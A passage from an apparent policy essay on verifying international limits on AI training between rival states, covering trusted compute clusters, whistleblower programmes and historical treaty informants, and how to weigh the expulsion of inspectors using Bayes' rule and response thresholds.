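Smaller secrets are easier to steal, since twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility among a million, such as a particular combination of training settings. The prover would therefore have to approve the questions, or at least the program that generates them, before the machines received any secret data. A mismatch would cause more trouble. Faulty chips also produce mismatches, so the verifier would want details, and the prover would come under the most pressure to reveal more when the two sides trusted each other least.

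The verifier may also be unable to supply machines it trusts. Chinese inspectors re-running an American model's training might have to use the same type of Nvidia chip, and Beijing has already voiced suspicions about Nvidia's H20. The inspectors could buy chips at random from ordinary dealers in several countries. That would make it hard for anyone to tamper with the chips they used, but it would not protect them from a flaw built into every chip of that type.

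### Where to put it and who would run it

A trusted cluster can be small. One with 1,000 chips would cost roughly $40 million to $50 million, so the two states could afford several. Each cluster's location would determine who could interfere with it.

| Location | Main danger while it operates | After a rupture |
|---|---|---|
| The prover's territory | The prover has the time and privacy to attack the verifier's machines | The prover can lock the verifier out |
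| The verifier's territory | The verifier can seize the prover's records | The prover stops sending records |
| A neutral country | The host may spy or give in to pressure from either side | Checks can continue if both sides keep sending staff and the prover keeps sending records |

A site in the prover's country would be the easiest to agree on, because the prover's secrets would never leave the country. If the machines kept nothing after each job, the verifier would also lose few of its own secrets when the prover seized the machines.

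To use a neutral site, the states would first have to agree on who paid for electricity and repairs, how staff got visas, and whether the host could expel one side's team. A neutral body could run the machines, but Coe and Vaynman warn that this works only if both states trust it to report cheating and to keep their secrets from each other. After UNSCOM, a prover would have good reason to worry that an intelligence service had recruited some of the technicians.

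The prover's guards would give it a veto over checks wherever the cluster was located. If the rules stopped all work when either side's team was absent, the prover could end the checks by withdrawing its guards. If work could continue without them, the prover would stop sending secrets, which would also prevent further checks.

### Whether AI secrets are too valuable to risk

Lessons from nuclear inspections may not carry over to AI, even if they are sound. Measuring a warhead may reveal something about its design, but a rival would still need plutonium, factories and years of work to use that information. Stolen model weights are a finished product, which a rival with enough chips could run the same day.

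Algorithms may be an even more attractive target because they are small enough to memorise. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, an idea that gave a rival one year's progress would be worth as much as tripling its chips. For the example site with 100,000 chips, that would mean buying another 200,000 for $8 billion to $10 billion. No state would risk that much to reassure a rival if it thought a leak at all likely. Daley says it is a matter of conjecture whether monitoring of AI computing can check compliance without exposing secrets when the opponent is a state.

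The sceptical case is weakest for model weights, because a room that releases only a few bits a day cannot leak a model. A single smuggled drive would defeat this protection, though. AI secrets also lose their value faster than warhead designs, so a prover could submit only records that were a year old, when rivals might have discovered the same methods themselves. However, the verifier would then learn of a violation a year late.

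The sceptics have the better argument about algorithms, because a few dozen answers may be enough to reveal a useful hint, and the technicians who examine a training program might remember it. States that agreed with the sceptics would probably refuse to have their training re-run, even in a guarded room. They could still agree to limits that a rival can check from outside, as the naval powers did with battleships, but for AI those limits would cover only chips and large buildings.

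## Insiders who report violations when disclosure is treason

A rival can count chips and large buildings from outside, but usually only the people who work in a data centre know what the chips compute. In a whistleblower programme, the verifier offers those people a safe way to report a violation and a reason to use it. According to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), the office that runs such a programme has to attract reports and then process them. Both are harder between hostile states because the employee is informing on a government to its rival.

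### A private room near the office

Baker and colleagues doubt that encrypted messages would protect employees whose government films them at work or has tampered with their computers. They would have staff meet the verifier in person:

1. The verifier secures a building near the developer's offices.
2. The prover regularly sends the relevant employees there, whether or not they have anything to report.
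3. Every visit lasts equally long, so a long conversation gives nobody away.
4. Each employee reads the prover's declarations about his or her own work on a guarded computer. Both sides supervise, but neither can see the screen.
5. The employee tells the verifier privately whether the declarations are true.

The fourth step lets people expose a violation they didn't know about. An engineer who spent March working on a system for cyberattacks might read a claim that the site was training a weather model that month.

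Employees could describe a violation and suggest where to look, but could not hand over models, data or code. The prover could ask employees afterwards whether the verifier had pressed for secrets. That protects the prover from spying, but the prover could also use the questioning to frighten staff.

A prover might also send impostors or keep some people away. The verifier could check the visitors against published papers and social media, and test whether they knew what their jobs required. Covering everyone would be impractical at large suppliers such as the chipmaker TSMC or Amazon's cloud business, which each have about 100,000 employees.

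Interviews can also catch people who don't want to report anything, because people who have agreed to lie may contradict each other. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have an explicit right to interview staff. Scher and Thiergart think states could start interviews and whistleblower programmes within a year. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

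*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests rewarding whistleblowers as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues would pay only for independently confirmed reports, and they also suggest offering whistleblowers asylum. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cancel any non-disclosure agreement that stopped people from reporting violations.

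### The arithmetic of leaks

The formula for sampling records also applies to leaks. If n people know about a violation and each independently reports it with probability p, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 100 people and a 1% probability each, the chance is about 63%. It falls to about 10% if only ten people know, or if each of the 100 has a 0.1% probability of reporting. A state therefore reduces the risk of a report about as much by making its staff ten times less likely to report as by telling a tenth as many people.

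Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three well-known models. The last two columns apply the formula to their counts.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors | Chance of a report at 1% each | Chance at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 287 | 94% | 25% |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 | 99.5% | 41% |
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 | over 99.9% | 71% |

The companies defined contributors differently, and the GPT-4 count leaves out Microsoft, which helped provide the computing. But many contributors work on one small part of a model and might never learn that the whole project broke an agreement.

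The chance of a report also depends on how long the violation lasts. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting in a given year, there is only about an 8% chance that at least one of 100 people will report during the 29 days the example site needs for a run of 10^26 operations.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation, because colleagues live under the same police and hear about the same arrests. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the state has vetted and frightened its staff so well that nobody will talk, and that otherwise each person has a 10% chance of reporting. The average is still 1% per person, but the chance of at least one report from 100 people falls from 63% to about 10%, and telling another thousand people would hardly raise it.

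The number of people who know also depends on the type of violation. Baker and colleagues expect a hidden data centre to involve builders, maintenance and security staff, chip and energy suppliers, and people in finance and procurement. Undeclared work at a known site, which satellites are least able to detect, needs none of the builders or suppliers. Fewer people would therefore know about it, namely researchers, officials, the site's operators and anyone who had falsified the monitoring data.

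### Three people who disclosed secret weapons

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have an air force. In March 1929 the Berlin weekly *Die Weltbühne*, edited by Carl von Ossietzky, published an article by the aircraft designer Walter Kreiser about secret German military aviation. According to BGH (1992), a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the article disclosed that two military units were posing as civilian ones, one within the airline Lufthansa and the other at a Berlin airfield. Each had 30 to 40 aircraft, some of which were at times abroad.

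In November 1931 Germany's supreme court sentenced Kreiser and Ossietzky to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets. It held that citizens owed loyalty to their own country and had no right to publicly denounce its breaches of international law. Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky served just under eight months before an amnesty, but the Nazis arrested him again in 1933, and he died in 1938 from the effects of his detention.

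Ossietzky's daughter later tried to have the case reopened, arguing that the French army had already known the secrets. Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused, partly because the only relevant French intelligence report her experts could cite was dated six days after the article. One of those experts thought the Allies had already known of serious violations and learned further details from *Die Weltbühne*. The Allies did not visibly act on this information. Their arms inspectors had left Germany in 1927, and their last occupying troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years early.

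Germany punished such disclosures less consistently than Ossietzky's case suggests. Tscheu (2026), in *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism*, reports that the supreme court convicted journalists of treason in only 11 cases during the Weimar Republic. Prosecutors dropped most proceedings against journalists who supported the republic, often because the Foreign Office asked them to. According to Tscheu, officials considered most of the pacifists' reports partly inaccurate, exaggerated or invented, so a foreign government would have had trouble knowing which to believe.

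Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Soviet institute that developed chemical weapons, where his duties had included keeping foreign spies from detecting traces of its work. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, wrote in the newspaper *Moscow News* that the institute had secretly developed a new and more powerful type of nerve agent while Moscow was negotiating a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. The security service arrested Mirzayanov that October for revealing state secrets, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1994. Russia and other governments signed the ban in January 1993 but did not add the new agents, known as Novichok, to the treaty's lists until 2019, after the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England.

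In October 1986, London's *Sunday Times* reported that Israel had built a large nuclear arsenal, based on the account and photographs of Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona. By then, Israeli agents had lured him to Rome and abducted him. An Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years for treason and espionage, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel had never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu had exposed no breach of it. Foreign governments imposed no sanctions over the arsenal, and Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it exists.

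None of the three disclosures led other states to act promptly. Famous cases may make disclosure look less effective than it is, however, because these people went to the press, whereas a government that quietly acts on a private report has good reason to keep the informant's name secret.

### Inspection by the people

In the late 1950s several American researchers wanted to make this kind of disclosure a legal duty. Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, proposed that disarmament agreements oblige citizens to report violations to an international inspectorate, which would protect them and could help them leave the country. Inspectors would post test letters to themselves from all over the country to check whether anyone was interfering with the mail. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) described a similar approach, in which inspectors would look for violations "in people, not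 in places".

In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) revived the idea for a world without nuclear weapons and collected the earlier proposals. Lewis Bohn, who had developed the idea independently of Melman, wanted every participating government to make it a crime to hide a violation from the inspectors. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested that the accused government pay a tax-free reward of $1 million, which it would get back if the report turned out to be wrong. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed asylum for informants and their families. Transcend's *Protecting Whistleblowers* describes a similar right to asylum in a model treaty to ban nuclear weapons.

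In a 1958 poll in six countries, the share of people who said they would report someone in their country who was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons ranged from 50% in Britain to 83% in Japan. Across all six, 84% of scientists and engineers said they would, compared with 69% of everyone else. But *Arms Control Procedure* (Portnoy, 1971) notes that it is unclear how many people took "someone" to include their own government. The poll did not cover the Soviet Union, where Melman thought inspectors might have to work almost entirely without the public's help.

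In 1960 a scientist asked Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would accept such a system, and Khrushchev said he was ready to sign at any time. This committed him to nothing, since there was no treaty to sign. Portnoy saw that a legal duty to report violations would be weakest when it was most needed. People whose government's instructions conflict with a treaty will probably do nothing, especially if changed circumstances seem to justify the violation. A hostile government could also stop informants from collecting rewards or leaving the country.

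### What US and Chinese law allow

Neither the United States nor China has adopted anything like this duty. Under the US Espionage Act, a person who gives national defence information to a foreign government can be sentenced to life in prison or, in some cases, death. Someone who passes on a company's trade secrets to benefit a foreign government can be sentenced to 15 years in prison under the Economic Espionage Act, even if the information is not classified. Government employees with secret evidence of wrongdoing can take it to inspectors general or to the intelligence committees of Congress.

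Newer protections for AI workers also cover only reports made within the country. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain safety staff who warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about catastrophic risks, but it would not protect an engineer who warned the Chinese government.

In China, a person who illegally gives state secrets or intelligence to foreigners normally faces five to ten years in prison under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, and life in especially serious cases. Article 113 allows the death penalty if the harm is particularly grave. In 2023 China extended its Counter-Espionage Law to other documents and data related to national security, which could include an AI company's records. Citizens have a constitutional right to report officials who break the law, but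 only to Chinese state bodies. Rules issued in 2022 reward people who report threats to national security, so a colleague could be paid for turning an informant in.

The United States offers more legal routes for complaints at home, but in both countries reporting to the rival is a serious crime. Both governments would have to write an exception into their laws before a whistleblower programme could begin, and either could repeal it as soon as relations broke down.

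### Who can still talk after a rupture

Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could run a whistleblower programme without the prover's cooperation, but could not hold the regular private meetings that make it effective. If relations break down, the verifier loses its meeting room near the office, and the prover can question everyone it sent there. When staff all visit equally often, the list of visitors doesn't reveal who reported a violation, though a frightened government might treat everyone on it as a suspect.

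Apart from recruited spies, the verifier's best sources would be people the prover can't reach, such as former employees who have emigrated and staff of foreign suppliers. They may know how a site was built or what a laboratory was planning, but their knowledge goes out of date. Current employees could still report while abroad, if their government let them leave the country. Baker and colleagues think that anonymous internet services might be safe enough for people the state doesn't watch closely, which probably excludes its leading AI researchers.

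Outsiders can also watch the researchers. Rotblat proposed that scientists keep a register of colleagues with relevant skills and note when they change jobs or stop publishing. These signs would be weaker evidence in AI, because companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

### True reports and planted ones

A prover might plant false reports to waste the verifier's time or discredit the programme. Honest insiders can be mistaken, and an offer of asylum gives others a reason to invent things. Rafid Alwan, an Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999, described mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist. The United States used his story in its case for invading Iraq in 2003, and Alwan admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

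Suppose the verifier starts with a 5% suspicion that the prover is cheating. If it is, there is a 60% chance that someone will report it. If it isn't, there is still a 20% chance of a false report. When a report arrives, the probability of cheating rises only to

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 14%.

Suppose the report contains details that the verifier can check, such as a building's location or a delivery date, and that half of true reports but only 2% of false ones pass the check. Passing then raises the probability that the report is true to about 80%.

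Portnoy proposed checking reports in three stages, modelled on the European Commission on Human Rights, which had rejected about 95% of more than 4,600 applications without asking the accused government for comment. The rival power would first compare each report with its own satellite images and other intelligence. It would then put the serious ones to the accused state, which could offer documents or admit inspectors. Sanctions would follow only if the state could not clear itself or correct the violation. After relations break down, the rival can still carry out the first stage, but the accused state may refuse to answer.

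Questioning the source also helps. Before the *Sunday Times* published Vanunu's account, it had nuclear scientists question him in detail. Rotblat would ignore anonymous reports and investigate the person behind each of the others. His approach conflicts with the anonymity that Baker and colleagues want, unless the verifier knows who the informant is and the prover does not.

Unlike Vanunu, an AI insider might be able to bring evidence that the verifier could check without trusting the insider. If the prover handed over the top hash of its log before the rupture, an employee could smuggle out a tiny file containing one log entry, its secret random number and the roughly 30 hashes that link it to the top. The verifier could then confirm that the entry came from the prover's records. But a cheating state would probably have kept its secret run out of that log, so the employee might only be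 able to show that an innocent-looking entry was false.

### Fewer people in on the secret

Melman estimated that producing 200 to 400 long-range missiles would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of labour. No state could easily keep that many workers quiet. Portnoy warned that a ban on all nuclear weapons would be a harder case, because a small group of scientists and politicians might assemble a few warheads in secret. Training a large AI model already involves far fewer people than building a missile force, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes AI research as harder to detect than its historical counterparts.

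Baker and colleagues expect the number of insiders to fall further as AI systems take over engineering and research. GPT-4 had 287 contributors. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94% with 287 people and 26% if automation reduced the group to 30. A state that needs only 30 people can also choose the most loyal. If that lowered each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report would be 3%.

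A state would still need leaders to order the work and staff to build and maintain data centres, and these people would be hard to replace. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone would have to remove that training before cheating, and that person could become an informant. After a rupture, though, the prover could have a few trusted specialists remove it, and the modified AI systems would have no safe way to contact the verifier anyway.

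### Whether to invite the risk

A verifier that asks for reports after a rupture is asking people to risk prison or death for information it may never act on. The verifier's country would gain most of the benefit, while the informants and their families would bear most of the danger. Informants also cannot know how large the danger will become, because a harsher government may take power. This happened to Ossietzky, who died under the Nazi dictatorship after first being sentenced by a court of the Weimar Republic.

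Rotblat answered the charge of disloyalty by appealing to a wider loyalty to mankind. Some engineers working on a secret training run may want to stop it if it could endanger millions of people, and a verifier that refused to listen to them would not make them any safer. This is a good reason to keep a channel open for people who have already decided to speak.

It is a poor reason to revive the legal duty to report, because after a rupture an engineer under such a duty could be punished at home for speaking and condemned abroad for staying silent. Large cash rewards are also hard to defend if the verifier cannot get informants out of the country. A more careful verifier would offer asylum to whole families, encourage people to leave before reporting anything, and destroy any record that could identify those who stayed.

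Accepting reports only from insiders who can leave with their families would make the verifier less likely to hear about a violation. If each of 100 insiders had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the verifier would have a 63% chance of hearing about it. Under this rule, if only ten could leave, that chance would fall to about 10%.

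## What the loss of access itself reveals

A verifier that has lost its inspectors and heard from no insider still knows that the prover shut the inspectors out. A violator has an obvious reason to do this, but so does an innocent state that is angry or afraid. Bayes' rule shows how much suspicion the expulsion deserves. If p is the chance of a violation before the expulsion, v the chance that a violator would expel inspectors and c the chance that a compliant state would, then afterwards the chance of a violation is

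pv / (pv + (1 − p)c).

Suppose p is 10%. In calm times, violators might expel inspectors with probability 0.6 and compliant states with probability 0.02. Of 1,000 states, 100 would be violators and 900 compliant. Sixty of the violators and 18 of the compliant states would expel their inspectors, so a state that did so would have about a 77% chance (60 in 78) of being a violator.

In a crisis, v might be 0.7 and c might be 0.4. Then 70 violators and 360 compliant states would expel their inspectors, and an expulsion would raise the chance of a violation only to 70 / 430, or about 16%. Violators expel inspectors more often than in calm times, but expulsion is a much weaker signal because so many compliant states do the same. The strength of the signal depends on the ratio of v to c, which falls from 30 to 1.75.

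These probabilities are invented, and there have been too few expulsions to measure the real ones. The result also depends on the verifier's starting estimate. If the verifier already put the chance of cheating at 50%, the crisis expulsion would raise that to about 64%.

### Why a cheat may keep its inspectors

A violator that expels inspectors when relations are calm nearly reveals its violation. It can instead obstruct them by issuing visas late, letting a camera lose power or saying that nobody is available to unlock a room. Compliant states sometimes do these things too, so obstruction is weaker evidence. If violators obstruct inspectors with a probability of 0.5 and compliant states with a probability of 0.3, seeing obstruction should raise an initial 10% estimate of the chance of a violation to only about 16%. A violator that does need to expel its inspectors has a reason to wait for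 a diplomatic dispute or provoke one, because the dispute offers another explanation for the expulsion.

North Korea obstructed inspectors in this way in 1993 and 1994. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, North Korea let them do little more than maintain seals and cameras. By December 1993 the agency's head thought such limited access no longer gave any meaningful assurance. In May 1994, without expelling the inspectors, North Korea hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that destroyed the evidence they needed to work out whether it had removed plutonium in earlier years.

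### North Korea cuts the seals

North Korea froze the reactor and related plants under an October 1994 deal with the United States, and IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. In October 2002 the US government announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. The consortium that supplied North Korea with fuel oil under the deal then suspended deliveries. On 12 December North Korea said it would restart its plants to generate electricity.

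The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) reports that North Korea had cut most of the seals at the reactor by 21 December. The next day it cut the seals and disabled the cameras at the pond that held more than 8,000 spent fuel rods. Over the following two days it did the same at the reprocessing plant, which could extract plutonium from the rods. On 27 December it told the inspectors to leave. They managed to take the recordings from all 15 cameras with them, according to the IAEA.

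Expelling inspectors during such a quarrel would have been weak evidence by itself that North Korea wanted more than electricity. The seals it chose to break were more informative. North Korea needed the reactor and fresh fuel to generate electricity, but it did not need to disable the cameras at the spent fuel pond. It said it was preparing the reprocessing plant to store future spent fuel safely. The IAEA had also offered to switch from monitoring the freeze to ordinary safeguards, and had listed the equipment that would have to stay. A state that wanted only electricity would have lost little by accepting, but North Korea ignored the list.

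The verifier also had reason to start with an estimate above 10%, because the IAEA had judged North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement since 1993. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 11 January 2003, 15 days after ordering the inspectors out, although the treaty requires three months' notice. In October 2006 it reported its first nuclear test.

The expulsion of the inspectors was more a sign of what North Korea was about to do than of what it had already done at Yongbyon, where they had watched the frozen plants for eight years. It also came too late to warn of the suspected enrichment programme, which they had not been monitoring.

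### Iraq shuts the inspectors out

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, after it had stopped cooperating with them and just before American and British air strikes. Iraq did not let inspectors return until late 2002. That autumn, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme and was making chemical and biological weapons again. The United States and Britain gave these weapons as their main reason for invading in March 2003. Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for them after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had no active programmes when the war began, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004).

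A CIA review group later found that the analysts had relied heavily on information from before late 1998. Because they had lost access, their picture of Iraq still dated from a time when its record of concealment was recent. According to Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report*, a summary of an official inquiry's findings, analysts also wrongly took the high price Iraq paid for some aluminium tubes as a sign that they were for nuclear work, and failed to ask what Iraq would look like if it had no weapons programmes.

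In terms of Bayes' rule, they had estimated v but not c. An Iraq without weapons also had strong reasons to keep inspectors out. Saddam Hussein feared for his regime, and UN inspectors had helped the United States intercept his guards' radio traffic.

Better judgements were possible at the time. SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* reports general agreement by 1998 that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended, with only a few questions open. This overstates the agreement, since UNSCOM still suspected that Iraq was hiding weapons. But Iraq's refusal to cooperate gave little further support to either view.

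### Russia suspends New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty, and said the United States would have to stop supporting Ukraine before the treaty could resume. A week later Russia stopped sending notifications about its missiles, but it promised to stay within the limits.

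The suspension looked like the crisis case, because Russia's anger over Ukraine explained it well enough. Russia had ended inspections, data updates, notifications and the exchange of missile test data. The US government could easily have overcounted the evidence by treating these as four independent signs of a violation. If each were 1.75 times as likely from a violator as from a compliant state, a 10% suspicion would have risen to 51%. But the dispute over Ukraine explained all four, so together they deserved little more weight than one.

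American analysts could still watch Russia's missile bases by satellite. For 2024, the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) found with high confidence that Russia had not far exceeded the limits, but that it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, was 1,549 warheads, according to the Arms Control Association. That was one below the limit, so adding two warheads would have exceeded it. The next annual report, in January 2026, again estimated that Russia had not significantly exceeded the limits, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*.

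Satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried. Under the treaty, inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads, up to ten times a year. Without those visits, the detection threshold rose from a few warheads to a larger number that the public report does not give. The State Department had warned in 2023 that its confidence would fall further if Russia kept withholding access, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*. Nobody outside Russia knows the true count, so the American judgement remains untested, whereas later events confirmed the suspicions about North Korea and refuted those about Iraq.

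The Russian case still shows the value of checking again after access is lost. Suppose that satellites would reveal a large violation 80% of the time. If they reveal nothing, the estimated probability of a violation falls from, say, 16% to about 4%. An AI verifier could use satellites in the same way to look for new data centres. They wouldn't help it detect an undeclared run at a known site, because the site looks the same from above whatever its chips are computing, so the estimate would stay at 16%.

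### Telling a fault from a decision

Monitoring equipment should send signals regularly enough that the verifier notices at once when the signals stop. Scher and colleagues would give an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain it. The state would then have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a formal demand. If a site's meters report daily, these steps could take about seven days. In that time, the example site with 100,000 chips would perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the forbidden run. If the meters report monthly, the steps could take 36 days, but the site would finish the run in 29 days.

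That timetable holds only if someone demands an inspection. Under the draft, an inspection requires consensus in an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of itself. States that wanted reliable warning would have to remove that veto.

Frequent signals also produce frequent false alarms. If 50 sites each had one channel that failed on 1% of days, the verifier would get a false alarm every two days on average. With two independent channels per site, some site would lose both on the same day only about once every 200 days. But if each site's two channels shared a power line that failed on 0.1% of days, this would happen about every 18 days. A shared communications link may similarly have cut off several Russian radiation stations at once in 2019. The channels should therefore use different power supplies, cables and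 equipment.

Redundant channels can show that somebody decided to cut the signals, but not why. States could also agree beforehand how to handle innocent interruptions, with an end date for each pause and a substitute for the missing data. New START inspections stopped because of COVID-19 and never restarted, and the treaty set no deadline for Russia to either resume them or openly refuse.

### A cheaper way to protest

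An agreement can make expulsion stronger evidence of a violation by giving an angry but compliant state a milder way to respond. It might let a state send home inspectors of one nationality, or bar visits to sensitive buildings for 60 days, as long as the meters kept reporting. Suppose three-quarters of the compliant states that would have expelled all inspectors in a crisis chose a milder response instead. The probability that a compliant state expels everyone would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and a full expulsion would then raise the chance of a violation to about 44% instead of 16%.

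Violators would use the milder option too. If half of those that would have expelled everyone chose it instead, the figure for full expulsion would be about 28%. The gain would be smaller but still useful, and the verifier would still get meter readings from every state that chose partial suspension. The states would have to decide in advance which readings nobody may suspend, because a violator would ask to suspend the ones that could expose it.

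Putting the most important signals in separate agreements also helps. When the United States withheld its New START notifications from Russia in June 2023, it kept announcing missile launches and major exercises because agreements from 1988 and 1989 covered those, as the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) explains. No separate agreement protected New START's promise not to interfere with satellites, and some experts worried about losing that promise when the treaty expired in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026).

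A notice period gives other states time to react, but only if monitoring continues until it ends. Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice, during which the departing state would give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. A state that expelled the inspectors on the first day could instead complete a dozen forbidden runs at the example site before the year ended. A state that leaves in 15 days, like North Korea, gives its rivals more reason for suspicion than one that gives notice and lets the inspectors stay, since few violators would do that.

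### Should refusal count as a violation?

Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or that an agreement could make the refusal itself a procedural violation. There is a good case for the presumption, because the prover controls most of the evidence and, without a penalty for withholding it, a cheating state would always do better to shut inspectors out than to let them find a violation. A penalty would also discourage compliant states from expelling inspectors in anger, so the remaining expulsions would be stronger evidence of cheating.

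But presuming that a state violated the agreement because it expelled inspectors only determines how others respond, and adds no evidence of a violation. If a verifier attacked every state that expelled inspectors in a crisis like the one above, about five in six of its attacks would hit compliant states. Even in the calm case, almost one in four would. A compliant state that expects to be punished as a violator whatever it does has less reason to stay compliant.

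An arms race can start if each side presumes that the other has cheated and drops its own limits. Bugos cites an estimate that American and Russian strategic forces would roughly double if both countries loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers could carry. The US government could not certify that Russia was complying with New START, but it stayed within the limits until the treaty expired.

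Treating the expulsion of inspectors as a breach in itself is safer than treating it as proof of cheating. In December 2002 the IAEA's head reported that the agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material, but he did not say that it had diverted any. He recommended warning North Korea that it would be in further breach unless it restored the safeguards. An AI agreement could likewise set fixed penalties for expelling inspectors and require separate evidence before anyone concluded that a forbidden training run had taken place.

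### Matching the response to the evidence

How much evidence a response needs depends on the cost of being wrong. If a response does harm L when the state is innocent and prevents harm G when it is guilty, it is worthwhile only if the chance of a violation is above

L / (L + G).

Pausing chip sales might do 1 unit of harm if the state is innocent and prevent 9 if it is guilty, so the pause would be justified if the probability of guilt were above 10%. A military strike that would do 9 units of harm if the state is innocent and prevent 1 if it is guilty would be justified only above 90%.

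Applied to the earlier figures, this suggests roughly the following scale.

| Evidence | Chance of a violation | Response it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| One channel fails | About 10%, as before | A technical query and a repair visit |
| Repeated obstruction, or expulsion in a crisis | About 16% | A deadline for an explanation, closer watch from outside, and matching steps that are easy to reverse |
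| Expulsion in a crisis although milder options were available | About 28–44% | A finding of procedural breach and a halt to chip sales |
| Expulsion in calm times | About 77% | Sanctions, and preparations to leave the agreement |
| Expulsion plus independent proof, such as a verified log entry from an insider | Above 90% | Release from the limits, and stronger measures if the danger is immediate |

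Baker and colleagues list further steps for ambiguous findings, such as more frequent sampling at the suspected site, more intrusive checks and a temporary shutdown of the prover's chips. These need the prover's cooperation, so a verifier should use them when obstruction begins, before it is expelled. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, which would stop a state from combining many small, deniable violations into a large one. Chips that need a renewed licence to keep running would shut down automatically after a rupture, whatever its cause.

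The American response to Russia in 2023 was at the cautious end of this scale. The United States withheld its own data only after confirming that Russia would not send any, warned Russia before each step and offered to reverse every step. This avoided a race while the treaty lasted, but inspections did not resume.

The scale is least reliable when the verifier fears a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and their draft agreement allows sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on "credible evidence" of an attempt to build it. If a strike would prevent 99 times as much harm as a mistaken one would cause, the formula would justify it at a suspicion of just over 1%, even if no inspector had been expelled. A strike on a nuclear power could start a catastrophic war, which makes the harm from a mistaken strike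 (L) far larger and should raise the threshold again. But governments may disagree about the size of both harms. They may also trust evidence that is wrong, as many of those who acted on the 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons did. The draft would require a state that used force to publish its purpose and the conditions for stopping. The council would review the action, but possibly only after the strike.
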